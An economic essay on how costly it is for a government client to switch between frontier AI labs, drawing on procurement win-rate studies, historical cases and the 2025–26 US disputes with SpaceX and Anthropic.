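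Safety testing is partly transferable. AISI used the same 70 tasks for every model in its comparison, so a client that owns its tests can keep them when it changes labs, but the old results won't apply to the new lab's model. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its methods to them. A client that tested lab B's model with methods it had developed for lab A's could make the same mistake and overlook a dangerous ability as well as a useful one.

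Monitoring also depends on experience with a particular model. Anthropic disclosed that its monitors checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000. According to Mint, a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. If a client had a similar arrangement and B's model set off ten times as many alarms, the client's reviewers would have 500 cases a week instead of 50, and at first they couldn't tell whether the model was more dangerous or merely different.

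A client that switches labs may also lose outside expertise. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own employees. Such evaluators will learn where to look inside one company, and much of that knowledge will be useless at another.

Benchmarks don't measure the work of switching labs. A client that moves between two labs with equal scores can still need a year of approvals, rewriting and testing.

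### What six months of delay costs

A six-month gap matters more when the field is moving quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Six months of progress has therefore grown from 3 points to 7, which is nearly the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

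Suppose the delay cost of 20 in the base example stands for losing six months of progress at the current rate, and the cost rises in proportion to the progress lost. The last row assumes the rate doubles, a guess made only to show the effect.

| Points gained per year | Points lost in six months | Cost of delay | Highest price A can charge | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 86 | 70 |
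| 14 | 7 | 20 | 97 | 76 |
| 28 | 14 | 40 | 100 | 77.5 |

At the doubled rate, switching would cost 117, so the client would rather go without the year's work than hire B, and A could charge up to 100, the full value of the work. If models were improving that fast, the work might also be worth more. The client might then prefer hiring B to going without, but A could charge more than 100.

The length of the lag matters as much as its size. If B starts 7 points behind and catches up steadily within a year, the client is 3.5 points worse off on average for that year. If B stays 7 points behind for three years, the total loss is six times as large. A client whose work depends on having the best model, such as defending networks against other frontier models, should worry most about a lasting gap, while one that uses the model to summarise documents may not care about either gap.

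Extra computing power can make up for some delay. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a lab six months behind in its methods could match the result with about 1.6 times as much computing power. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, so the ratio may be quite different for frontier models, and the client would still have to find the machines.

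### Whether AI-assisted research protects the leader

The gap between labs might change if the leader's model helps to build its successor. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Epoch AI designed the scale Anthropic used, on which "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at that level or the one below, where people and AI collaborate. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

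A share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26 per cent took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast, assuming that shares of work correspond to shares of time. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, since people still have to check what it does. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the constraint as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's index is also the company's own account of a single lab. An incumbent's advantage depends on how much more its model helps than its rivals' models help them, and the index can't show that.

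Cunningham and colleagues model AI progress as a whole. Better methods produce more capable AI systems, which help researchers find still better methods, but each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. Progress accelerates without more researchers or chips only if the first effect outweighs the second. They roughly calculate that this would require each extra point on Epoch's index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising.

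Their threshold also bears on whether a leader pulls away. Suppose A and B have equal staff and machines, each uses only its own models for research, and A is 7 points ahead because it has better methods. At 9 per cent a point, A's research is

1.09⁷ ≈ 1.8

times as productive as B's. But A has already found the easier improvements, so to match B's percentage rate of improvement it would need to be

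1.15⁷ ≈ 2.7

times as productive. A's methods therefore improve about 30 per cent more slowly than B's, and the gap in capability narrows. If the effect rose to 20 per cent a point, A would be about 3.6 times as productive and the gap would widen.

In this simple case, B follows the same path as A half a year later. The delay stays the same if progress speeds up or slows down, but the capability gap grows when progress speeds up and shrinks when it slows down. Real labs will not have equal resources. B can learn from what A publishes or sells, which helps it catch up. A can use the income from a better model to buy more machines, which helps it pull away. Cunningham and colleagues include this kind of economic feedback in their analysis.

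They also describe several bottlenecks. If labs run short of machines for experiments, a better model will help the leader less, and a client that can supply a successor with computing capacity will be in a stronger position. A better model would also help less if AI systems could do most research tasks but lacked the judgment to choose good ones, because progress would still be limited by the supply of experienced people. A lead might also be narrow. A lab could have better ways to optimise training without having a model that is better at the client's own work.

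The current estimate is that AI-assisted research gives the leading lab a real advantage that does not yet grow by itself. But the estimate is rough, and the rise from 1 to 26 per cent at Anthropic took six months, so a client signing a five-year contract can't safely assume that the effect will stay below the threshold until the contract ends.

### Access to a model and an unfinished training programme

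A client that only wants to use an existing model has close substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in the summer of 2026, and several other labs were about half a year behind. Suppose setting up B's model would cost the client 4 and the delay would cost another 2. Switching would then cost 68, including B's price, so A could charge at most 6 more than B. If A had better-paying customers, it would leave, and the client would lose little.

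Such a client can also keep a downloaded open model on its own machines as a reserve. AISI points out that providers can't change or withdraw a model once a user has the weights. But a reserve model that starts 8 points behind the frontier will be 22 points behind a year later if the frontier moves at 14 points a year.

An unfinished training programme is harder to replace. The client may own the checkpoints, but B has its own training code, data and ways of judging whether a run is going well. B might need months to understand A's work and could easily decide to start from its own latest model instead. If that model is as good as the one the client had, the client loses little beyond the money already spent and the time it takes to switch labs.

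The problem is greatest when the project is ahead of everyone else, as Forethought's proposal intends. Suppose the project's model is a year ahead of the commercial frontier and B is six months behind that frontier. Replacing A would then set the client back by 18 months, or 21 points at the current rate. At the cost of delay used above, that adds 60, bringing the cost of switching to 137 for work worth 100. Dismissing A would harm the client less just after A had handed over a finished model, because the client could use that model while B prepared the next one.

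## How often incumbents win recompetitions, and what that shows

Contractors who sell to the US government often hear that incumbents usually win recompetitions. GovDash, which advises contractors on bidding, puts the incumbents' win rate at 70 to 80 per cent but names no dataset, and better-documented counts are mostly lower. A high win rate would support Williamson's view that the threat of dismissal is weak if incumbents won because agencies couldn't readily replace them, but the rate alone doesn't show why they win.

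### What the US federal figures count

The most clearly defined count comes from Nation Analytics, a market research firm that sells its findings to contractors. According to Ware's *Report looks at how companies get an edge on federal contracts*, it covers all of the roughly 250 service contracts and task orders (orders for particular work under a broader contract) worth $50 million or more that federal agencies awarded competitively in fiscal 2016. Most were recompetitions worth $50–100 million, for work lasting three to seven years. Incumbents won 63 per cent of the awards, but many of those had only one bidder. Excluding single-bid awards, incumbents won 52 per cent.

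The two percentages give a rough idea of how many awards had one bidder. Let *x* be that share, and suppose that incumbents won all of them. Then

(0.63 − *x*)/(1 − *x*) = 0.52,

which makes *x* about 0.23. In other words, about 57 of the 250 awards had one bidder, and incumbents won about 100 of the other 193. If newcomers won some of the single-bid awards, the share must have been higher. For example, it would be 29 per cent if incumbents won nine in ten of them. But Nation Analytics may have subtracted the single-bid wins without changing the total. In that case they made up only 11 per cent of all awards, and incumbents won 58 per cent of the contested ones.

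The 250 awards may also include new requirements, which have no incumbent and made up 14 per cent of the major opportunities. If they do, incumbents won 63 of every 86 awards for existing work, or 73 per cent. The same set of awards can therefore give an incumbent win rate anywhere from close to 50 per cent to one in GovDash's range, depending on how the awards are counted.

Even a 52 per cent win rate is well above chance unless there are only two bidders. Agencies typically received between two and five bids. The table compares the incumbents' 52 per cent with each bidder's chance if all were equally likely to win.

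| Number of bidders | Chance of an equal bidder | Incumbent's chance as a multiple of each rival's, at 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 33% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 20% | 4.3 |

If these four cases were equally common, a bidder with the same chance as its rivals would win 32 per cent of the time, so incumbents would be winning about 1.6 times as often as by chance. That is a real advantage, but rivals still win nearly half of the contested work.

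Other industry figures are close to this one. Acquisition Talk's *How often do incumbent contractors win the recompete?* quotes a contracting officer who guessed that incumbents had won not much more than half of the contracts he awarded. Taylor (2017), in *NEW research on trends in contract wins*, reports that in a 2016 survey of contractors by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, just over half of incumbents kept their work, while companies won 26 per cent of their bids for new contracts. Companies were about twice as likely to win when they already held the work, though they also choose which new work to bid for.

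According to the same survey, the incumbents' win rate had dropped by 21 per cent in a year. The earlier rate was about 65 per cent if that is a relative fall, or about 72 per cent if it means percentage points. *Brian Friel*, a Federal News Network interview with the Bloomberg Government analyst of that name, cites a 2015 report by his company that also found a fall of more than 20 per cent, but the interview gives no starting rate.

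If the surveys are roughly right, much of the change must come from how agencies choose contractors, because contractors' specialised skills and equipment can't have lost a fifth of their value in a year. Taylor attributes the change to a stronger emphasis on competition and to awards that go to the cheapest bidder who meets the minimum technical standard.

### Buyers that leave out the cost of switching

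In space programmes, incumbents reportedly lose most of the time. The Space Review's *Fixing the curse of incumbency* cites a 2003 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, according to which incumbents had lost more than 90 per cent of recent competitions for space hardware. The article, written from a losing contractor's point of view, gives estimates of the loss rate between 50 and 90 per cent and acknowledges that nobody has compiled the figures. For federal contracts in general, the consultancy Wolf Den Associates estimated in 2012 that incumbents were winning roughly 30 per cent of the time, about the same rate as bidders for new work, according to Washington Technology's *Does low-price contracting put incumbents at risk?*

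These are mostly industry estimates, and they probably cover few space hardware competitions. Even if they are right, replacing a space contractor can be expensive. The Space Review reports that the government chose a new contractor for each generation of GPS satellites, and each new team had to learn the work, which caused extra expense and delay. It also reports that in the 1990s the government replaced a long-standing contractor on another programme with one that was unprepared, lost billions of dollars and went back to the original team.

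So incumbents can lose often even where switching is expensive, if the people who choose the winner ignore that expense. Federal procedures make this fairly easy. The law firm Reed Smith describes a case in which the Government Accountability Office, which hears protests from losing bidders, ruled that an incumbent has no right to extra credit for its status. Acquisition Talk points out that the contracting officer who buys a service is usually not the official who uses it, so an officer who saves 10 per cent on the price may never have to work with the new contractor.

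Ignoring switching costs can help or hurt a client. In the base example, if the client adds the switching cost of 35 to lab B's bid of 62, lab A can charge up to 97. If the client compares only the bids, A can charge no more than 62. A wins either way, so its win rate is the same, but the client saves up to 35 by ignoring the switching cost.

Now suppose B could do the work for 50. If the client compares only the bids, B wins by offering just under 55, A's lowest price, and the client bears about 90 once the switching cost of 35 is included. If the client had added the switching cost to B's bid, A would have kept the work for at most 85, so the client is about 5 worse off. The combined loss to all parties is 30, because the work now costs 85, including the switch, when A could have done it for 55.

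In the late 1970s, federal computer buyers complained that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, did not count the cost of converting software when it chose between suppliers. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1989) weighs that cost against the lower bids a buyer can expect when incumbents have no advantage. Cabral and Greenstein found the buyers' arguments for counting conversion costs insufficient. Their reasoning depends on bidders believing that the buyer would pay to switch, which is easier to believe of an agency replacing one of its many computers than of a project replacing its only lab.

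### Mainframes and the incumbent's own new products

The federal computer purchases are the best evidence on incumbency in a fast-moving technology. Shane Greenstein used government inventories to reconstruct which mainframes federal offices acquired between 1972 and 1983, in a study published in its final form in 1993. In *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, Greenstein (1990) first examined how often offices with machines from only one vendor bought from that vendor again.

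| Vendor already in the office | Purchases from the same vendor |
|---|---|
| Honeywell | 84% |
| Univac | 73% |
| Burroughs | 60% |
| IBM | 56% |
| Control Data | 46% |

IBM's rate was surprisingly low, since industry surveys found that about 90 per cent of its private customers stayed with it. Greenstein found that the rate was low because many offices still had IBM's 1400 series from the early 1960s, and software written for it did not run properly on IBM's newer System/360 and 370. Many people in the federal computer business instead blamed Jack Brooks, a congressman who oversaw computer purchases and, they believed, favoured IBM's rivals.

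He then estimated how offices chose among five vendors in 559 purchases, controlling for the type of work, the size of the machine and the agency. His coefficients imply that if an office already had a system on site from a vendor other than IBM, its odds of choosing that vendor over any particular rival were about 17 times as high. For IBM, the odds were about 7 times as high if the office had a System/360 or 370, but no higher if it had only older, incompatible IBM machines. These multiples are imprecise, but the difference between compatible and incompatible IBM machines is far too large to be due to chance.

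Once an office had one of a vendor's systems, how much it had invested in that vendor made little difference to whether it chose the vendor again. Greenstein suggests this would make sense if most switching costs were one-time costs, such as learning an operating system. Similarly, a ministry's first deployment of a lab's model might create most of its dependence on the lab, while a tenth deployment might add very little.

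A lab's new model could also be incompatible with its old one, as the System/360 was with its predecessors. If the client must rewrite its instructions and repeat its security approvals even to stay with the same lab, it loses less by choosing another. Suppose moving to B would cost the client 35, and moving to A's new model would cost 20 of that, 12 in set-up and 8 in delay. Staying would then cost the client A's price plus 20, and leaving would cost 97, so the most A can charge falls from 97 to 77. A recompetition would put more pressure on A at that point than a year later, when the client had adapted its systems to the new model.

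Greenstein says it is nearly impossible to tell from a record of choices alone whether an office chose the same vendor because switching was expensive or because that vendor had always suited it best. His comparison of compatible and incompatible machines comes closest to separating the two causes, because it holds the vendor constant and changes the cost of staying. Even so, the System/360 and 370 may simply have been better machines for the offices that owned them.

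### Four win rates from the same hundred contracts

It is hard to infer from renewals that a client depends on its contractor. The client presumably hired A because A was the best bidder, and if A is still the best five years later, it should win again. In the base example, A would beat B every time even if switching were free, because A's cost is 55 and B's is 62.

Decisions made before anyone opens a bid also affect incumbents' win rate. Suppose 100 contracts expire. The clients extend 40 without a competition and invite bids for the other 60. In 10 of those 60, the incumbent expects to lose and doesn't bid. In another 15, rivals expect to lose, so only the incumbent bids. The incumbent faces at least one rival in the remaining 35 and wins 18 of them.

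| What a researcher counts | Contracts incumbents keep | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests between the incumbent and a rival | 18 | 35 | 51% |
| All competitions | 33 | 60 | 55% |
| Competitions the incumbent entered | 33 | 50 | 66% |
| All expiring contracts | 73 | 100 | 73% |

A survey that asks contractors about the bids they submitted would give an incumbent win rate of 66 per cent, while a count of contested awards would give 51. Neither would include the extensions, where dependence may be greatest. US agencies could also buy mainframes from one vendor without competition, which is called "sole-sourcing". Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, found that long experience with an incumbent helped to explain which procedure an agency used. The decision to hold a competition is therefore related to incumbency, and a study that starts with the bids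 misses that relationship.

The bias can also go the other way. A client that is happy with its contractor may extend the contract, and hold a competition only when it wants to replace the contractor. Incumbents would then lose many competitions even though clients rarely replaced a contractor that performed well.

The 15 single-bid awards are just as ambiguous. Rivals may have stayed away because switching would have cost the client too much, or because the incumbent was good and cheap. In Neeman and Orosel's model, the threat of a rival bid disciplines the incumbent even though no rival ever bids.

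### The terms on which incumbents renew

A better test is to compare what the client gets when it renews with what a newcomer would offer. If the incumbent exploits the client's dependence, its price should be higher or its service worse.

Mark Zupan applied this test to American cable television and found that only 7 of 3,516 communities, about one in 500, did not renew with the incumbent. US law partly explains this figure, which on its face is the strongest evidence of lock-in in any of these industries. As Neeman and Orosel note, the Cable Communications Act of 1984 allowed a city to refuse renewal only if the company had broken the franchise agreement and had been given an adequate chance to put things right.

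In *Cable Franchise Renewals*, Zupan (1989) compared 59 renewal agreements with 66 new franchises that other cities awarded at about the same time. The new franchises show roughly what a city could get when it had no incumbent. According to Crocker and Masten, only two of the six terms he examined, the number of channels and the price of the leading pay service, differed significantly. Zupan concluded that serious opportunism was uncommon. He credited penalty clauses, the cities' bargaining power, the companies' concern for their reputations and the threat that a city would run the system itself.

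This counts against the most pessimistic reading of the 7 in 3,516 figure, but the test could miss a milder form of hold-up. A sample of 125 agreements may not reveal moderate differences. More importantly, a new company still has to build its network, while the incumbent has already built most of its own. In the base example, A charges 62 both when it first wins the work and when it renews, but by renewal its avoidable cost has fallen to 55, and it keeps the extra 7. Zupan's comparison is good evidence that incumbents were not charging the equivalent of 97, but it can't show that they passed their savings on.

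Robin Prager also found that cable companies behaved fairly well. Crocker and Masten report that her first study covered 92 Massachusetts communities between 1973 and 1981, most of which had adequate competition for the franchise and reasonable prices and service afterwards. *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets* (Prager 1990) surveyed officials in 221 communities across the country and found that some companies had broken promises, but not severely. Communities were more satisfied with companies that ran more than twenty cable systems, which had more business to lose from a bad reputation.

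More than a fifth of the communities nevertheless reported major disputes, construction delays, poor to fair quality or similar trouble. Crocker and Masten object that Prager and Zupan had no comparable group of cities under ordinary regulation, so there is no baseline for judging whether a fifth is high. The officials' reports may also be unreliable, since officials tend to justify their own choices.

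Prager found that officials were less satisfied in cities that had awarded the franchise competitively. This may be because bidders promised too much in order to win or, as Crocker and Masten point out, because cities chose competition when they already expected trouble.

Evidence from French towns shows a clearer link between price and renewal. In *Water Under the Bridge*, Chong, Saussier and Silverman (2015) studied municipal water services, which some towns run themselves and others contract out. They found that large towns were less likely to renew a company that charged an excessive price, while in small towns an excessive price made no difference to renewal. They attribute this to small towns having weaker outside options.

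Some towns do carry out the threat to take the work back. *Contracting Back Municipal Water Services* counts more than 200 switches from private to public management between 1998 and 2014, and more than 200 in the other direction. These switches show that contractors had to take public management seriously as an alternative, though they don't show how often a given town would switch. A government that wants a frontier model has a much bigger budget than a French city, but it may be in the same position as the small town because it can't train such a model itself.

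Price cuts can be evidence of competition even when incumbents win. Washington Technology reports Wolf Den's estimate that incumbents who kept federal work often had to charge 20 to 30 per cent less than under the previous contract. If A had been charging 76, a 25 per cent cut would bring its price to 57, below B's price and barely above A's cost. Someone who counted only wins would miss this fall of 19. But Wolf Den's figure comes from a time when agencies were buying mainly on price, and incumbents may have made some of the cut by using cheaper staff and providing a worse service.

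### Rivals that stop bidding

The number of bidders is easier to observe than quality. Zupan's other cable study, *The Efficacy of Franchise Bidding Schemes in the Case of Cable Television* (1989), used data from 66 cable systems. As Crocker and Masten summarise it, customers paid less where more companies had competed for the franchise. A Purdue University dissertation, *Essays in cable television*, found that cable companies exploited their customers after the government deregulated prices, but less so in several markets where other cable companies already operated nearby. A neighbouring company could presumably extend its network more cheaply than a distant one could build a new one.

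Fewer rivals may bid with each round. *Maintaining competition in recurrent procurement contracts* (Iossa and Waterson, 2019), a study of London's buses, identifies three reasons: the winner learns from the work, newcomers face entry costs they can't recover, and the client has to pay to switch. London has put its bus routes out to tender repeatedly for decades, and *TfL concern at London bus market as FirstGroup re-enters* (Stonham, 2025) reports worries inside Transport for London that costs will keep rising as fewer companies bid. This is despite the fact that a bus can run on another route, which should favour competition. FirstGroup returned to the market in 2025 by buying an existing operator with 90 route contracts, so it replaced one bidder instead of adding another.

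Losing bidders may leave the market if they have no other work. Albalate, Bel and colleagues examine 215 tenders for expiring urban water contracts and warn that frequent renewal could concentrate the market further (*Contract Renewal in Urban Water Services, Incumbent Advantage, and Market Concentration*, 2022). The number of companies selling to the US government fell by 3 per cent in fiscal 2025, with most of the loss among the smallest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractor Giants Dominate, Tier of Small Firms Shrinks* (2026). AI labs face less of this risk because they earn most of their income elsewhere and can stay in business without the client. They may still decide that preparing a bid is a waste of their researchers' time.

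Several bids do not guarantee real competition either, especially if the client has an interest in one of the bidders. Italian local authorities ran tenders in which companies they owned could compete. Formica, in the thesis *L'industria aeroportuale italiana tra incertezze del passato e sfide del futuro*, says these auctions simply kept the public incumbents in place and calls the resulting savings embarrassing. A government that held shares in its AI contractor would also be tempted to favor that contractor.

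### Performance after a change of contractor

The most direct evidence would come from clients that switched contractors. If the new contractor soon did the same work as well and as cheaply as the old one, the incumbent's advantage was probably small. If the work suffered for years, the client had good reason to fear switching. The Space Review's examples support the second conclusion, but it chose them to argue for incumbents.

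Comparing an incumbent's performance fairly with its successor's is difficult because clients tend to switch when the work is going badly. Bad spells often end without a change of contractor, so the new contractor may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway. It may also get blamed for ordinary start-up problems. The most useful cases would be those in which the incumbent left for reasons unrelated to its performance, such as closing that part of its business. A researcher could then compare the incumbent's normal performance with the successor's in its second or third year, and count the first-year losses as a switching cost.

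In federal services, challengers often plan to hire the incumbent's workers at lower pay, a practice the industry calls "incumbent capture". The Space Review reports that incumbents lose partly because they bid with their current, more expensive teams, while a challenger can budget for lower salaries in its bid and make the offers later. When most of the workers accept, the client keeps the same people under a new company, so a smooth handover is little evidence of how the client would cope without them.

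### From buses and mainframes to a frontier lab

Federal service contracts probably make a frontier lab look easier to replace than it is. A worker whose job depends on one government office may have to accept a lower salary from the successor contractor, but an AI researcher can go to another lab or stay with the incumbent, which has plenty of other work. The typical contract in Nation Analytics' sample was also worth $50–100 million, small enough that a company could build the skills to compete for the next one.

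Cable franchises are poor evidence for a different reason. A cable network can't be moved to another city, and in the 1980s the law protected its owner at renewal. The figure of 7 in 3,516 reflects those conditions, which a government could avoid in its contract with a lab. Zupan's finding that companies behaved reasonably doesn't transfer easily to AI labs either. Cable companies had thousands of similar cities to impress, and anyone could compare two cities' channels and prices, which would be impossible with a classified AI project.

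The mainframe market was more like the market for access to AI models. It had a handful of large vendors, rapid technical change and customers whose software tied them to one supplier. Its record suggests that an incumbent lab would win most renewals as long as its new models worked with the client's existing systems, and would be much more likely to lose them when they didn't. But an office could test a rival's mainframe before buying it, while a client that hires a lab to train a new model has to choose based on what each lab promises to deliver.

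Space hardware is the closest match for that kind of project because a few contractors develop complicated new systems and their engineers hold much of the knowledge. Incumbents' reported loss rate of more than 90 per cent suggests that governments do sometimes dismiss such contractors, and The Space Review's account suggests that the consequences can be severe. The government could at least keep using the GPS satellites already in orbit while a new team built the next generation. To have the same protection, an AI project would need its own finished model.

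## What happened when the US government tried to drop SpaceX and Anthropic

Most recompetitions happen on a date known years in advance. The US government gave little notice when it publicly threatened to drop the rocket company SpaceX in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, though it relied on both. It kept most of its SpaceX contracts after officials looked into the alternatives. The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's models in October 2026, after missing its own deadline.

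### The threat to SpaceX

On 5 June 2025, during a quarrel with Elon Musk over a tax and spending bill, President Trump wrote that the government could save billions by ending its contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied the same day that SpaceX would begin to decommission Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. No other American company was flying regular crews to the station. NASA buys flights on Dragon and does not own the capsules, so it could not have handed them to another operator.

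The administration looked for substitutes only after the president made his threat. On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts, according to Investing.com's *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Each scorecard was to list a contract's value and whether viable competitors were available. White House and Pentagon officials concluded that most of the contracts were critical to national defence or NASA's missions, though some remained under review.

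A scorecard of this kind shows whether somebody else could do the work, but it omits what the agency would lose while switching, which also affects whether a threat to switch is credible. Including those losses would only have strengthened the case for keeping SpaceX.

The report relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies had some reason to call the contracts indispensable because they had awarded them. White House officials reached the same conclusion even though the president wanted something to cut. The claim that SpaceX went on winning work despite the quarrel is weaker, because Investing.com's main example is a $5.9 billion Pentagon award from April, before the quarrel started.

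Losing the contracts would have hurt SpaceX. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* notes that when SpaceX later prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies were critical to its business. But for most of the contracts, the president's threat was not credible.

Musk's threat had a similar weakness. If SpaceX had grounded Dragon, it would have lost NASA's payments and probably the trust of every other agency it sold to.

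Other governments had already started to worry about depending on SpaceX. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the European Union recommended developing its own satellite providers, partly because Ukraine relies on SpaceX's satellite internet on the battlefield.

### What the Pentagon bought from Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its tools into agencies that do classified work, according to a BBC investigation published in Spanish as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*.

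In 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* reports that the company said it had built them to handle classified material and to perform better in languages important to national security. The Pentagon was buying access to finished models that Anthropic had adapted for a group of customers, not paying Anthropic to train a new frontier model.

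Much of the use was through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the data company Palantir operates. According to the BBC's sources, analysts collected satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). At 40 hours a week, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. Palantir sells the system, so the figure may be inflated. But even if it is ten times too high, the Pentagon would have lost a great deal by going without AI altogether.

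The Pentagon's other option was to switch to a different lab. Several had comparable models, but the Pentagon had not prepared one to take over. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute. He reasoned that if the model had fallen behind the frontier, the forces would have had to keep using it (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had been defending the department's handling of the dispute, so this admission is more believable than most of what he said about it.

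### Two exceptions and an ultimatum

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans to do either, but wanted the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes". It gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree.

Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) lists what officials threatened to do if Anthropic refused. Anthropic could lose a contract worth up to $200 million. The government might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to let the military use its tools. It might also label the company a "supply-chain risk", a term for a supplier whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. Using both powers would have been odd, because the government would have been treating Claude as both indispensable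 and too dangerous to buy.

The day before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final offer". About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) quotes his promise that American forces would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

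Hegseth was in effect accusing Anthropic of hold-up. Whether the accusation is fair depends on who tried to change the terms after the Pentagon came to rely on Claude. The BBC says the Pentagon pressed the company to remove existing safeguards. Newsmax's *US Used Anthropic's Claude AI in Iran Attacks* (2026), relaying CBS News, instead says the dispute escalated after Anthropic "sought to impose guardrails" that explicitly prohibited the two uses. If the limits were in place when the Pentagon started using Claude, the Pentagon was asking for better terms. An appeals court later found that Anthropic's refusal of a particular contract term had prompted the order against it, which fits the BBC's account somewhat better.

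The Pentagon argued that a vendor inserts itself into the chain of command when it restricts lawful uses. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no say in operational decisions.

Switching costs alone make it hard to explain why the Pentagon went ahead with dropping Anthropic. The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either thing Anthropic prohibited, so the restrictions should have made little difference to it at the time. In the base example, suppose lab A charges 62 and its restriction costs the client another 5. Staying then costs 67 and leaving costs 97, so the client should complain and stay. Dismissing the lab makes sense only if the client also values something else at more than 30, such as the freedom to change its plans later or the effect on its other suppliers.

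Federal judge Rita Lin, of the Northern District of California, later found evidence of the second motive. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the government had acted "based on a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. A lab that considered only this contract's value to the Pentagon could easily have thought the threat was a bluff.

Having other labs to choose from also helped the Pentagon less on this term than it would have on price. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's red lines. If every capable lab had insisted on them, the Pentagon would have spent time and money replacing Anthropic without getting the terms it wanted. The Pentagon has since signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, so OpenAI presumably found wording it could accept.

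### Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems

The day after the order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Newsmax cites two sources who said the American military used Claude in connection with the attack. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that defense officials had already praised the model to reporters, and that one admitted disentangling it would be a "huge pain in the ass". Palantir used Claude for its most sensitive military work and would probably need a deal with one of Anthropic's competitors.

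Early estimates of the delay were fairly short. Newsmax, citing Defense One, reported that replacing Claude could take three months or longer. Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said engineers were already working to put other models into government-controlled systems.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon told Anthropic that the label took effect immediately, and defence contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the department, according to RTÉ (2026). The military could keep using Claude for the rest of the six months.

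This overlap made the dismissal much less costly. Amodei said he had discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon, and that he did not want American forces to lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". In the base example, suppose lab A keeps working while lab B prepares, and this reduces the cost of delay from 20 to 5. Switching then costs 82 instead of 97, though the client may have to pay both labs for a while. But the saving depends on the incumbent's behaviour, since a lab that wanted to make its removal painful could have withdrawn its support engineers in the first week of the war.

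The Pentagon was still using Claude when the six months ended in late August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved, but he didn't explain whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. In October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk, which got the same answer from a spokesperson, reported that the use ended eight months after the Pentagon designated the company.

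Accounts differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude in Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon kept using Claude until the week before its October statement, for research, intelligence analysis and operations against Iran. Some of them said analysts used it through Maven. Sankar said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models, but did not say when.

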